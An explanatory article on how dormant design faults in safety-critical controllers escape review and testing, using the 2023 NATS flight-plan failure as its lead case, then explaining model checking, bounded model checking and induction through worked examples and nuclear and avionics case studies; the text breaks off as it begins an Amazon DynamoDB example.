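# Finding rare failure triggers in safety-critical controllers and in neural networks

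## What is a rare trigger condition, and why do reviews and tests miss it?

Most of the computers that fly aircraft, keep trains apart and shut down reactors are reliable, but some pass their reviews and tests, work for years, and then fail on a combination of events that nobody had tried. Safety engineers call the underlying flaw, which was present from the start, a design fault. The combination of events that exposes it is a rare trigger condition. Engineers have several ways to look for these combinations before they occur in service, and researchers are now trying to extend these methods to neural networks.

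The UK's flight-plan system failed in this way on 28 August 2023. The system, FPRSA-R, belongs to NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. It works out which part of each flight's planned route lies in UK airspace and passes that part on for display on air traffic controllers' screens. At 08:32 it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next.

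Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, had added waypoints (named points along the route) to the ones the airline filed. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit, accepting a candidate only if the airline's own plan also contained it. The first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, failed this check because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was Deauville in Normandy, code DVL. The airline's plan also contained the code DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake, North Dakota, which the aircraft was due to pass about six hours before it reached the UK.

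The software had therefore calculated a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at roughly 60 an hour instead of the usual busy-period rate of about 800.

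In its own investigation, NATS lists six features that had to coincide. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code. Both had to lie outside UK airspace, one on either side of it, and one had to be close to the exit point. The airline's plan had to include the earlier waypoint but omit both the later one and the actual exit point. If any one of these features had been missing, the plan would have gone through. More than 15 million plans had gone through since September 2018, including plans for earlier runs of the same flight.

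Finding the flight plan message that caused the failure took almost four and a half hours. Engineers restarted the software and then the hardware, which didn't help, because the message stayed at the front of the queue and re-entered the system at every reconnection. NATS called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, and by 12:58 the supplier had shown them how to isolate the message. At that point nobody knew why it had caused the failure. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75m and £100m, though NATS found no safety incident resulting from it.

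### Terms

A *controller* is the hardware and software that reads sensors and commands and determines what a machine or plant does next. FPRSA-R only prepares data for people, so it is a controller in a loose sense at best, but it failed the way controllers fail. A controller's *state* is all the information it holds at one moment that can affect what it does next. For the flight-plan system, that includes the queue, the half-processed plan, and which of the two machines is live. A *transition* is one step from a state to the next, triggered by an input or the passing of time. A *property* is a precise, checkable statement of what the system must always or never do. A good property to check for the flight-plan system would have been that no single flight plan ever stops both machines.

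A *dormant defect* is a flaw that has no effect until a particular input, or a particular sequence and timing of inputs, turns it into a failure. Those inputs are its *trigger condition*. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, points out that software does not wear out as hardware does. Its faults are present throughout, and the randomness in its failures comes from the inputs. The paper also notes that a fault can produce a wrong output or corrupt the internal state, which may affect only later outputs. A tester who watches the outputs can therefore trigger the defect without noticing it.

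### Different ways of being rare

In the NATS case, the *value* of an input was unusual. The flight plan arrived in the normal way at a normal time, but it contained a problematic combination of ordinary elements. One of these was a duplicated waypoint code, and the Civil Aviation Authority's review estimates that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another.

Other triggers consist of ordinary inputs in an unusual order or with unusual timing. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides by Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer who collects rare failures, describes a military processor that lost exactly one subroutine when it restarted at certain temperatures. Its memory needed regular refreshing to keep its contents. The memory controller set the refresh rate by reading a few address lines as the reset signal rose, but the processor started slightly earlier on the same signal and had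 already begun changing those lines. Some of the resulting values switched refresh off. Most of the code ran often enough to keep its memory refreshed, but one routine ran too rarely and was lost. Temperature mattered because it changed how fast the signal rose. Blowing air at the same temperature over the parts on a bench did not reproduce the fault.

Other trigger conditions fall outside the *design assumptions*. In May 2008, while a Space Shuttle was loading fuel, one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the rest, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other. None of the four computers was faulty. Driscoll traces the trouble to a crack through a diode in a separate box that sent messages to all of them. The cracked diode behaved as a capacitor, a possibility that analyses of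 diode failures do not normally include. This weakened the first bits of each message, so some receivers registered them and others did not.

### Why design review misses them

Reviewers think of scenarios one at a time, such as a sensor failing or a message arriving late. A list of 30 such conditions has 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 593,775 sets of six. Reviewers can't go through them all, so they rely on their judgment of which combinations are credible.

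That judgement is weaker than it feels. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has under 5,000 hours of hands-on time with real systems, almost none of it in the environment where those systems operate. Aircraft of a popular type together fly more than 5,000 hours in a few days. A designer who says "that can't happen" therefore means "I haven't seen it in 5,000 hours", but the system is typically required to fail no more than once in 10 million to a billion hours.

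The NATS case complicates the usual explanation that nobody thought of the trigger, because NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoints. The supplier missed that piece of logic while coding. Both companies told the review that safety checks before the system entered service could not reasonably have found the case. The review panel, however, would have expected the supplier to test the specified behaviour and NATS to check it on delivery. The panel has the stronger argument, at least for the missing logic, because testing a rule that is already in the design document doesn't require guessing a particular route over North Dakota.

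A reviewer could more easily have missed how the parts interacted. Disconnecting on corrupt data, having a backup take over at once, and holding each message in a queue until the receiver has dealt with it are all sensible choices. Together, they let one bad plan take down both machines and keep them down. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just stopped the primary.

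### What failure-free testing can show

Testing has a different problem, which is that the number of trials limits how small a failure probability it can rule out. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If a tester sees no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p large enough to make that chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is about 3. So n trials without a failure can show only that p is below about 3/n at that confidence level.

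The flight-plan system's tests included over 400,000 plans and never hit the fatal combination. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about one in 130,000 plans. The system handles roughly 8,000 plans a day on average, so even if the test plans resembled real traffic, the tests could not rule out a shutdown every 16 days or so. Five years of live service without a failure could not rule out one every 20 months.

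Even five years overstates the operating record of the version that failed. In June 2024 a NATS engineer reran the flight plan that had caused the shutdown on the original 2018 version. That version handled it safely, because a separate check flagged the route as nonsensical and set the plan aside for manual handling. The supplier's 2021 rewrite of the code had left out this check without NATS knowing. The plans processed before 2021 are therefore no evidence about the version that shut down. After any code change, the operating record has to start again, at least for the parts the change affected.

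For a safety-critical controller, the required testing time becomes impractical. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that claim with the 3/n rule takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 340 years. The requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

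Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, and calculated the expected wait for the first failure in testing. It is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also tried fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

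Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will survive another period of the same length. They report that in data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Other branches of engineering get around this problem by testing parts under excess load, since a beam that holds twice its intended load will also hold the intended load. Software can't be tested this way because its failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

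There are exceptions. On Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that takes one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing if each input can be tested in a tenth of a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Computers have also become much faster. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation now makes very long test runs feasible, but the simulator and the program that checks the results may be wrong. They also object to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Sampling methods that steer towards failures need fewer trials but rely on further assumptions.

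### Testing every small combination

Testers may be able to choose trials that work better than random ones. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined records of real software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each one. In recalled medical devices, a single condition caused about two-thirds of the failures, and one or two conditions accounted for 97%. Failures in a web browser and a web server more often needed three or more conditions, but no failure in the records needed more than six.

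Covering all small combinations of conditions takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. For example, 34 on/off switches have 17 billion joint settings. But each test covers one setting of each of the 5,984 possible triples of switches, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every setting of every triple. If no failure needs more than three conditions, those tests will trigger every failure that the full 17 billion would.

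Failure records may understate how many conditions a failure can need. A failure that needs eight would hardly ever occur, and when it did, investigators might not find the cause, so it would be missing from the records. Combinatorial testing also covers only the parameters that testers thought to list. The NATS failure needed six conditions, which is within Kuhn's range, but they were relations between two versions of a route ("this code appears twice, and the airline filed only the first"). A tester has to think of such a relation before a tool can combine it with others.

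Tests are more likely to miss triggers that depend on order or timing. A controller that accepts any of ten commands at each step has 10 billion possible ten-step sequences, and some defects need thousands of steps to build up. Kuhn's group has since devised tests that cover every ordering of a few events, but these do little for Driscoll's processor, where the trigger was a time gap between two components waking up.

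Even testing every combination of input and internal state can miss a failure. Driscoll describes a Fortran routine that engineers had tested this way, but that still corrupted neighbouring code. The programmer numbered bits from zero and the compiler numbered them from one, so the routine sometimes wrote to a location 4,095 words beyond its target. For a long time, those writes changed only unused bits. Then a trivial change to a different routine shifted the memory layout, and the writes hit a live instruction. The tests missed this because no one had counted the memory layout as part of the state. Model checking, which automatically explores a model's states and transitions, also starts with deciding what belongs in the state.

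### Neural networks

Unlike these programs, a neural network gets its logic from training rather than from a programmer. A network is a function built in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with those outputs. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the examples, the layout and the measure of error, but they do not write down the cases that the network learns to distinguish. Those cases exist only as the joint effect of thousands or billions of weights. NATS eventually traced its failure to missing logic for duplicate waypoints.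 If a network confused Deauville with Devil's Lake, there would be no missing line of code to add, and a reviewer reading its weights would see only numbers.

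## How does exhaustive analysis find a failure sequence?

Conventional control logic, unlike a trained network, consists of explicit rules, so a program can follow them into every situation they allow. An exhaustive analysis does this to check every behaviour of a model instead of a sample. Model checking automates the process. An engineer supplies a model of the controller's logic and a property that should always hold. The tool then works out the model's reachable states, which are those it can get to from its starting state through some sequence of inputs. If the property fails in any of them, the tool returns a trigger condition in the form of a counterexample, a step-by-step sequence that ends in the violation.

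### Writing the logic as a state machine

VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, has checked control logic for the country's nuclear plants this way since 2008. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, by VTT researcher Pakonen, presents simplified versions of faults from real projects ("I&C" is instrumentation and control). One fault involves three redundant subsystems. An operator can disconnect a subsystem for testing or maintenance by turning a switch, and the logic is supposed to allow only one to be disconnected at a time.

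A smaller set of rules is enough to reproduce the fault. The controller has three switches and three memories, and subsystem 1 is disconnected whenever memory 1 is on, and likewise for the other two. The controller works in cycles. In each cycle it reads the switches and updates the memories as follows:

- If exactly one switch is on, its memory turns on and the other memories keep their values.
- If no switch is on, all the memories turn off.
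- If two or three switches are on, all the memories keep their values.

A subsystem can be newly disconnected only while its switch is on and all the others are off, so it seemed to the designer that two could never be disconnected at the same time.

To turn these rules into a model, write s1, s2 and s3 for the switches and m1, m2 and m3 for the memories, and mark the values in the next cycle with a prime (′). With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule for memory 1 becomes:

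m1′ = (s1′ ∨ s2′ ∨ s3′) ∧ (m1 ∨ (s1′ ∧ ¬s2′ ∧ ¬s3′))

Memory 1 will be on if at least one switch is on and either memory 1 was already on or switch 1 is the only one on. The other two memories have matching formulas. A state is a list of six on/off values, so there are 2^6 = 64 conceivable states. In the starting state, all six values are off. In the model, the operator can choose any of the eight switch settings in every cycle, so each state has eight outgoing transitions.

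### Stating the property

Engineers usually write requirements about the order of events in temporal logic. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) lists the usual operators, which describe a path, or one possible run of the model. G p means that p is true in every state of the path ("always"), X p that p is true in the next state, and F p that p is true in some future state ("eventually"). O p means that p is true now or was true at some earlier point. The symbol A means that a formula holds on every path, and E means that it holds on at least one.

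The table shows the common kinds of property for the three switches. The arrow → means "implies", and "none" is short for ¬s1 ∧ ¬s2 ∧ ¬s3.

| Kind of property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden combination | The three subsystems are never all disconnected | G ¬(m1 ∧ m2 ∧ m3) |
| Immediate response | Whenever switch 2 is the only one on, subsystem 2 is disconnected | G ((s2 ∧ ¬s1 ∧ ¬s3) → m2) |
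| Response in the next cycle | If subsystem 1 is disconnected and no switch is on in the next cycle, it reconnects in that cycle | G ((m1 ∧ X none) → X ¬m1) |
| No action without a cause | Subsystem 1 is disconnected only if switch 1 has been on | G (m1 → O s1) |
| Eventual response | Whenever subsystem 1 is disconnected, it eventually reconnects | G (m1 → F ¬m1) |
| Possible reset | Subsystem 1 can always still be reconnected | AG EF ¬m1 |

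The last two look alike, but "eventually reconnects" fails here because the operator might leave switch 1 on forever. "Can always still be reconnected" holds because, from every reachable state (AG), turning all the switches off provides a path (EF) to a state where memory 1 is off. Engineers use this form to look for outputs that freeze. In another of Pakonen's examples, function B is supposed to switch off function A. If nobody requests B within five seconds of A starting, A stays on permanently and B can never start.

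Bourke (2023), in *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems*, distinguishes safety properties ("something bad never happens") from liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). "If the heating is on, the temperature eventually exceeds 10" is a liveness property, and no finite recording can disprove it because the temperature might still rise later. Adding a deadline, such as "within 5 minutes," makes it a safety property, which a five-minute recording can disprove.

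Translating a requirement into symbols can introduce mistakes. *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller with two modes, where a signal c should change the mode from a to b. The logic passes the a signal on one cycle late, so the correct property has to refer to a's value in the previous cycle. The more obvious translation, "whenever a and c are on, b is on", misses this delay. An analyst who gets a counterexample therefore has to check whether the fault is in the design, the model or the property.

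### Searching every reachable state

The simplest search method is breadth-first. The tool begins with the starting state, applies all eight switch settings, and keeps every state it hasn't seen before. It then does the same for each of the new states, and continues until a round produces nothing new. For the three switches, the search goes as follows:

| Steps from the start | New states | What they are |
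|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Everything off |
| 1 | 7 | 3 with one switch and its memory on; 4 with several switches on and no memory on |
| 2 | 18 | 6 with two memories on and one of their switches on; 12 with one memory and several switches on |
| 3 | 15 | 3 with all three memories and one switch on; 12 with two memories and several switches on |
| 4 | 4 | All three memories and several switches on |
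| 5 | 0 | |

Of the 64 states, 45 are reachable. The other 19 can't occur. In 7 of them, every switch is off but at least one memory is on, and in the other 12, exactly one switch is on but its memory is off.

Two subsystems are out together at step 2, which already breaks the requirement. At step 3 all three are out. To explain how this happened, the tool needs to have stored, for each state, the state it came from. It follows these links back to the start and prints the sequence:

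| Step | Switches on | Subsystems disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The operator turns switch 1 off and switch 2 on within the same cycle, then does the same with switches 2 and 3. Exactly one switch is on in every cycle after the start, so the designer's rule allows each new disconnection, and there is never a cycle with all switches off to clear the old ones. The rule should have checked the other memories instead of the other switches. Pakonen's counterexample for the original design has the same sequence of switch changes.

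Breadth-first search reaches every state in the fewest possible steps, so no shorter sequence disconnects all three. But the shortest sequence isn't always the most likely. Hitting the same cycle twice would take unusual timing, since the cycles of such controllers are short. In the simplified rules, an operator who turns each new switch on slightly before turning the old one off gets the same result in five steps, because the memories keep their values while two switches are on. Pakonen describes analysts adjusting a counterexample in this way to make the tool's scenario more probable.

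### Repairing the design and checking again

One repair is to block a memory from turning on while another is on. Running the search again gives 1 new state, then 7, then 18, and then none. The repaired design has 26 reachable states, and none has more than one memory on, so the requirement holds for every sequence of switch settings, however long.

However, this repair breaks another property in the table, one that the faulty design satisfied: "whenever switch 2 is the only one on, subsystem 2 is disconnected". If the operator moves directly from switch 1 to switch 2, memory 1 stays on and blocks memory 2. Subsystem 1 stays disconnected and subsystem 2 stays connected, so a technician who trusted the switches would start work on a connected subsystem.

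A better repair replaces the old disconnection with the new one. When exactly one switch is on, its memory turns on and the other two turn off. The search then finds 20 reachable states, and both properties hold in all of them. Engineers who change a design therefore need to recheck every property, including those the old version passed.

### Handling sets of states without listing them

The original model of the three subsystems had 49 function blocks (the standard components engineers use to draw control logic) and 9.9 × 10^14 reachable states. A program that listed a million states a second would need about 31 years to finish. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, described how to avoid this by representing sets of states with formulas instead of tables that grow with every state.

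The usual representation of a set of states is a binary decision diagram (BDD), which works like a flowchart of yes/no questions. To check whether a state belongs to the set, you start at the top, answer a question about one variable at each box, and follow the arrows to "in" or "out". The questions always come in the same order. The diagram stays small because it merges boxes with identical continuations and leaves out questions whose answers make no difference.

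For example, 50 on/off variables have about 5.6 × 10^14 settings in which an even number of them are on, but the diagram for that set needs only 99 boxes. The first variable needs one box and each of the others needs two, because only whether the number of variables on so far is even or odd matters.

The search itself is still breadth-first, but each round now handles a whole set at once. If R is the set of states found so far and T(v, v′) is true when the model has a transition from v to v′, the next set is:

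R(v′) ∨ there is a v such that R(v) ∧ T(v, v′)

Each new set contains the old set and every state that can be reached from it in one transition. The tool computes this directly on the diagrams and stops when the set no longer changes. It then checks whether the final set contains any forbidden states. For "can always still be reset", it also works backwards from the states where the output is off, repeatedly adding the states that lead to those already in the set. The property holds if this backward set includes every reachable state.

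A BDD search that finishes without finding a failure proves the property for sequences of any length, just as listing every state would. The time and memory it needs depend on the size of the diagrams, which can vary greatly with the order in which they test the bits. A diagram that checks whether two 20-bit numbers are equal needs 60 boxes if it tests matching bits in pairs, but over a million if it tests all of one number's bits first. For many systems, no order gives a small diagram.

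The number of states is a poor guide to how long a check takes. *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (Pakonen, 2021) gives times for NuSMV, the model checker that VTT uses. In a 118-block model with 2.2 × 10^24 reachable states, NuSMV took 1.9 seconds to find that an operator could disconnect several channels by turning their switches at exactly the same time. Checking a 19-block model with only 2.7 × 10^17 reachable states took 14 seconds.

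### Searching up to a fixed number of steps

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) proposed a different approach called bounded model checking, which turns the question "is there a violation within k steps?" into a single formula. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for on/off values that make the formula true. It picks a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. If no values work, the solver reports that.

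Let v0, v1, v2 and v3 be the states of the three-switch model at steps 0 to 3, each made up of six on/off variables. The formula for k = 3 is:

I(v0) ∧ T(v0, v1) ∧ T(v1, v2) ∧ T(v2, v3) ∧ (B(v0) ∨ B(v1) ∨ B(v2) ∨ B(v3))

I(v0) requires everything to be off at the start. Each T requires one state to follow from another under the faulty design's rules, and consists of three formulas like the one for m1′ above. B(v) is the violation, m1 ∧ m2 ∧ m3. The whole formula has 24 variables, and any values that make it true give a counterexample, in which the switch variables in v1, v2 and v3 are the operator's actions. One solution is the sequence in the table, switch 1, then 2, then 3. The other five use the switches in other orders.

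For k = 2 the formula has no solution. The solver can establish this without trying every sequence, because each cycle turns on at most one memory, so two cycles can't turn on three. An engineer who stopped at k = 2 would have a correct proof that the three subsystems can't all be out within two steps, but the design would still be faulty. If the tool raises k one step at a time, the first counterexample it finds is the shortest.

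A sequence that violates an "eventually" property has to go on forever, so the search needs an extra condition. Biere and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts but, because of an error, takes in a 1 instead of a 0 at every shift. The formula requires three states in a row, none of them empty, with a transition from the last state back to one of the three. The solver finds the register full of 1s, which each further shift leaves unchanged. The property "can always still be reset" is harder to check this way, because it fails when no path leads from some state to a reset, whereas the solver searches for a path that exists.

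Within its limit, bounded model checking is often very fast. VTT used it to find seven of the faults covered in Pakonen's 2021 review. The models had between 2.3 × 10^13 and 4.5 × 10^28 reachable states, and each analysis took 0.2 to 2.3 seconds. *Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti 2003) describes the method as a complement to BDDs that finds many errors in systems too complex for competing techniques.

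### Extending the result to every length

Induction can turn a bounded result into a proof for sequences of any length. In its simplest form it has two parts. The property P must hold in the starting state, and no transition may lead from a state where P holds to one where it fails. For the second part, the solver looks for a solution to this formula:

P(v) ∧ T(v, v′) ∧ ¬P(v′)

If no step leads from a state where P is true to one where P is false, P can never stop being true. For example, suppose P is "at most one memory is on" in the repaired design, where a new disconnection replaces the old one. In the next cycle, either no switch is on and all the memories turn off, or one switch is on and only its memory is on, or several switches are on and the memories don't change. P stays true in each case, which completes the proof without searching the reachable states.

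Even when the formula has a solution, the design may still be correct, because the formula allows v to be a state that the design never reaches. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, use a small circuit that helps to show the problem. It rotates three bits one place to the right at every tick. It starts at 100, so it cycles through 100, 010 and 001. Suppose we want to prove that the first two bits are never both 1. This is true, but one-step induction fails to prove it, because the unreachable state 101 satisfies the property and the state after it, 110, doesn't.

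The remedy is k-induction, in which the solver checks whether a bad state can follow k good states in a row, instead of just one. Here k = 2 still fails, because the good states 011 and 101 lead to the bad state 110. But the only state before 011 is 110, so no run of three good states is followed by a bad one, and k = 3 succeeds. The tool must also run a bounded model check on the first three states from the start. Alternatively, the engineer can prove the stronger property that exactly one bit is 1, which passes one-step induction and implies the original property.

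Raising k doesn't always work, because a model may circle any number of times among good but unreachable states before moving to a bad one. Sheeran and colleagues deal with this by considering only paths that never repeat a state. A finite model has a longest such path, so the method always ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

Bounded model checking may take a long time to become complete. TU Graz's lecture slides *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2024) give a related test for completeness, which is to raise k until no path from the start can take k steps without repeating a state. For the better repair of the three switches, breadth-first search finds all 20 reachable states within two steps, but a path can visit all 20 without a repeat, which takes 19 steps. The bounded search would therefore have to continue to k = 20 to prove what one-step induction proves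 immediately.

Sheeran and colleagues tried their method on commercial circuit designs, checking whether two separately written versions of the same counter always gave the same output. For a 64-bit counter, the proof took about one second using one-step induction. For a 1,000-bit counter that visits only 2,000 of its 2^1000 possible states, it took 44 seconds and needed three good states in a row. An 11-bit counter also passed with one-step induction, but the proof took 49 minutes because a user could load a new value into the counter at any tick.

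## What has exhaustive analysis found in real controllers?

Engineers have run these searches on control logic for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and spacecraft, and have found faults that reviewers and testers had missed. They found most of these faults before the systems entered service, so nobody knows how many would have caused a failure.

VTT, the research centre behind the three-switch example, has published the most detailed record. Pakonen reports that VTT had found 66 confirmed design issues in nuclear control logic by 2020. By August 2025, when he defended his doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), the total for nuclear and rail projects had passed 100. An "issue" means that the logic breaks a stated requirement in at least one scenario, however unlikely.

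### Finland's nuclear plants

The 66 issues come from three projects. VTT checked parts of the protection system and actuator controls of Olkiluoto 3, a new reactor under construction, between 2008 and 2019 for STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator. At Loviisa, whose two reactors started up in 1977 and 1980, VTT checked the new control logic while the utility Fortum was replacing the control systems. For Hanhikivi 1, a planned reactor that the utility Fennovoima abandoned in 2022, VTT checked the diagrams that defined the safety functions.

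So VTT was checking new designs, even at Loviisa, where the reactors themselves were in service. Most of these designs had already been through testing or other conventional checks. Pakonen sorts the issues by what went wrong and by what it took to trigger them:

| Feature of the issue | Number out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The logic actuates equipment without a valid reason | 22 |
| Events have to coincide to within milliseconds | 20 |
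| An operator does something wrong, or at the wrong moment | 18 |
| Measurements take physically unlikely values | 14 |
| Several control systems interact | 8 |
| An output freezes permanently | 5 |

The counts overlap because one scenario can have several of these features. They also depend a little on who sorts the issues. In Pakonen's other paper from the same year, the timing count is 21, and 19 issues involve people, including maintenance staff.

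Unwanted actuations are hard to test for because a test normally checks that an input produces the right response, and there is no obvious input to try when the right response is nothing. An analyst can instead use a model checker to check a "no action without a cause" property. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021), in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, warn against drawing strong conclusions from how common these cases are, because earlier testing had probably removed more of the other kinds of fault and left unwanted actuations over-represented.

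One of their examples is a controller that holds a plant measurement at a target value. When an operator switches the control mode on, the logic stores the current measurement and uses it as the target. It works from four redundant sensor signals and ignores any flagged as faulty. If too many are faulty, it uses a preset value of zero instead.

The counterexample starts just after a restart, when the sensor signals are still invalid and the logic therefore outputs zero. In the next cycle, the signals become valid and the operator switches the control mode on. The logic stores the old zero as its target. Since the real measurement is almost certainly higher, the controller sends a "close" command that plant conditions don't require.

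To find this by testing, someone would have to restart the system while its sensors were invalid and then hit one particular processing cycle, or know to look closely at how two of the model's 73 blocks handled fault flags. The analyst who found it was checking a property about how the logic chose its target, not looking for unwanted actuations.

### Restarts, repeated commands and unlucky timing

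VTT has also checked railway logic. One of Pakonen's published examples concerns a set of points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one of two tracks. If the points receive requests to move both ways at once, the logic locks them where they are. When the conflict ends, it should release them. The counterexample has four steps:

1. The points move to position B on request, and the logic locks them there.
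2. The controller goes offline. While it is off, maintenance staff move the points by hand to position A, as they sometimes do.
3. The controller restarts while conflicting requests are active.
4. The conflict ends, but the points stay locked.

The failure happens because a memory keeps its value while the controller is offline, so after the restart it still records the points as being at B. A tester could have tried restarts, manual moves and conflicting requests one at a time and seen nothing wrong. The original model had 784 function blocks, and VTT used bounded model checking to find the sequence.

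Another failure needs only one mistake by the operator. A DECREASE command turns on an output called CLOSE, which should stay on until a measurement reaches its low limit. If the operator keeps the command on after that, CLOSE starts switching on and off. The model had 152 blocks and 2.6 × 10^61 reachable states, but the main difficulty was thinking of oscillation as a possible failure. An analyst did so only after a research study had found a related fault, and then wrote a property that forbids CLOSE from turning on and off three times in a row. The designers had used the same logic pattern in several of the system's functions.

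Pakonen disguises the origin of his examples, and he doesn't give the stage that either system had reached.

The timing faults can depend on a very specific sequence of events. In one design, a START signal lasts ten seconds after a plant condition becomes true, and a STOP signal lasts one second after the condition becomes false. If the condition becomes false, then true, then false again exactly one second after the first time, the STOP timer is just finishing its first pulse and does not start a second. The equipment receives contradictory commands and then no separate STOP at the end.

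### How much the Finnish results are worth

The analysis needed little computing time. On a laptop processor, the model checker took 0.17 seconds to find a fault in a six-block design with 3,940 reachable states. It took 5.1 seconds for the START and STOP example, whose original model had 156 blocks and 3.3 × 10^38 reachable states. The analysts' work takes longer. They have to model each supplier's function blocks by hand, often without access to the source code, then write the properties and interpret the counterexamples. According to Pakonen and colleagues, running the model checker is the only fully automated part of the process.

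By VTT's own assessment, the issues ranged in severity from ones that would make a periodic test fail or briefly disturb some equipment to ones that could disable a safety function or contribute to a leak of radioactive material.

These are potential effects, though, and Pakonen and colleagues stress that some issues may be purely theoretical. VTT often analysed a function in isolation, so another system at the plant might already guard against the problem. It also didn't model the plant itself. A temperature or pressure in the model can therefore jump to any value from one cycle to the next. In one case, the logic fails to act only if a measurement drops from above 10 to below 8 within a single processing cycle. In the 14 cases with physically unlikely measurements, the analysts tried and failed to find a more realistic version of the scenario.

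Pakonen notes that nuclear safety software fails so rarely in operation that analysts have trouble estimating its failure rate, so the results don't show that Finland narrowly avoided 66 accidents.

The clients still thought the work worthwhile. STUK says engineers may have no practical way to find such defects in a test field or plant simulator, because they can try only a limited range of signals and timings. It also treats harmless defects as useful evidence of how carefully a supplier works. Fortum similarly says that factory acceptance tests often don't cover very rare, short-lived states. Late corrections are expensive in this industry, since every design change needs internal approval and a major change to a safety system also needs the regulator's approval. Fortum helped develop VTT's modelling tool, so its opinion is not independent. Stronger evidence of the work's value is that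 Fortum modified two of the Loviisa systems, the reactor power control system and the reactor trip system, based on the results.

VTT had assumed in its checks that the hardware works. Pakonen and colleagues later added the failure of any one component to 13 of the industrial models, which increased the largest to 3.1 × 10^59 reachable states. The analysis times hardly changed, and the team found no new issues. They did not recheck the systems completely, so the study is stronger evidence that including failures adds little analysis time than that the plants can tolerate them.

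### Aircraft displays and flight controls

VTT usually applied model checking after other checks, but the US avionics company Rockwell Collins used it much earlier, while its designers were still changing the logic. In one project, the company checked software that decides which information appears on which cockpit screen. If a component fails, this software has to choose the most critical information and route it to the pilots from a working source.

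The engineers split the logic into five components, the largest of which had 1.5 × 10^37 reachable states, and checked 563 properties. They found and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the model. By the end of the project, the developers were rechecking the properties after every design change. The count of 98 is hard to compare with VTT's total because ordinary testing might have caught many of these errors later.

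Another Rockwell Collins project allows a more direct comparison of model checking and testing. Two independent teams worked from the same requirements to check the logic that manages redundant components in the flight software of an uncrewed aircraft that Lockheed Martin was developing. The team that used model checking wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, while the team that used testing found none.

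The comparison was not quite fair, because the testers spent less than half as much time as the model-checking team and did not run a comprehensive test programme. The errors were also less serious than their number suggests. Lockheed Martin rated six of them, all below the level that can affect the safety of flight. Two others led to changes in the requirements, three concerned requirements that this release did not yet implement, and one was redundant. Even so, many of the errors depended on intermittent faults or on several failures close together, which would have been very hard for testers to reproduce. Both teams concluded that model checking was the more cost-effective way to find design errors.

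### A 35-step sequence at Amazon

Amazon's best-known case involves a data store, but the fault would be familiar to a control engineer. Amazon's engineers describe it in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). DynamoDB, a database service launched in January 2012, keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its algorithms have to keep those copies consistent while machines fail, recover and lose messages.

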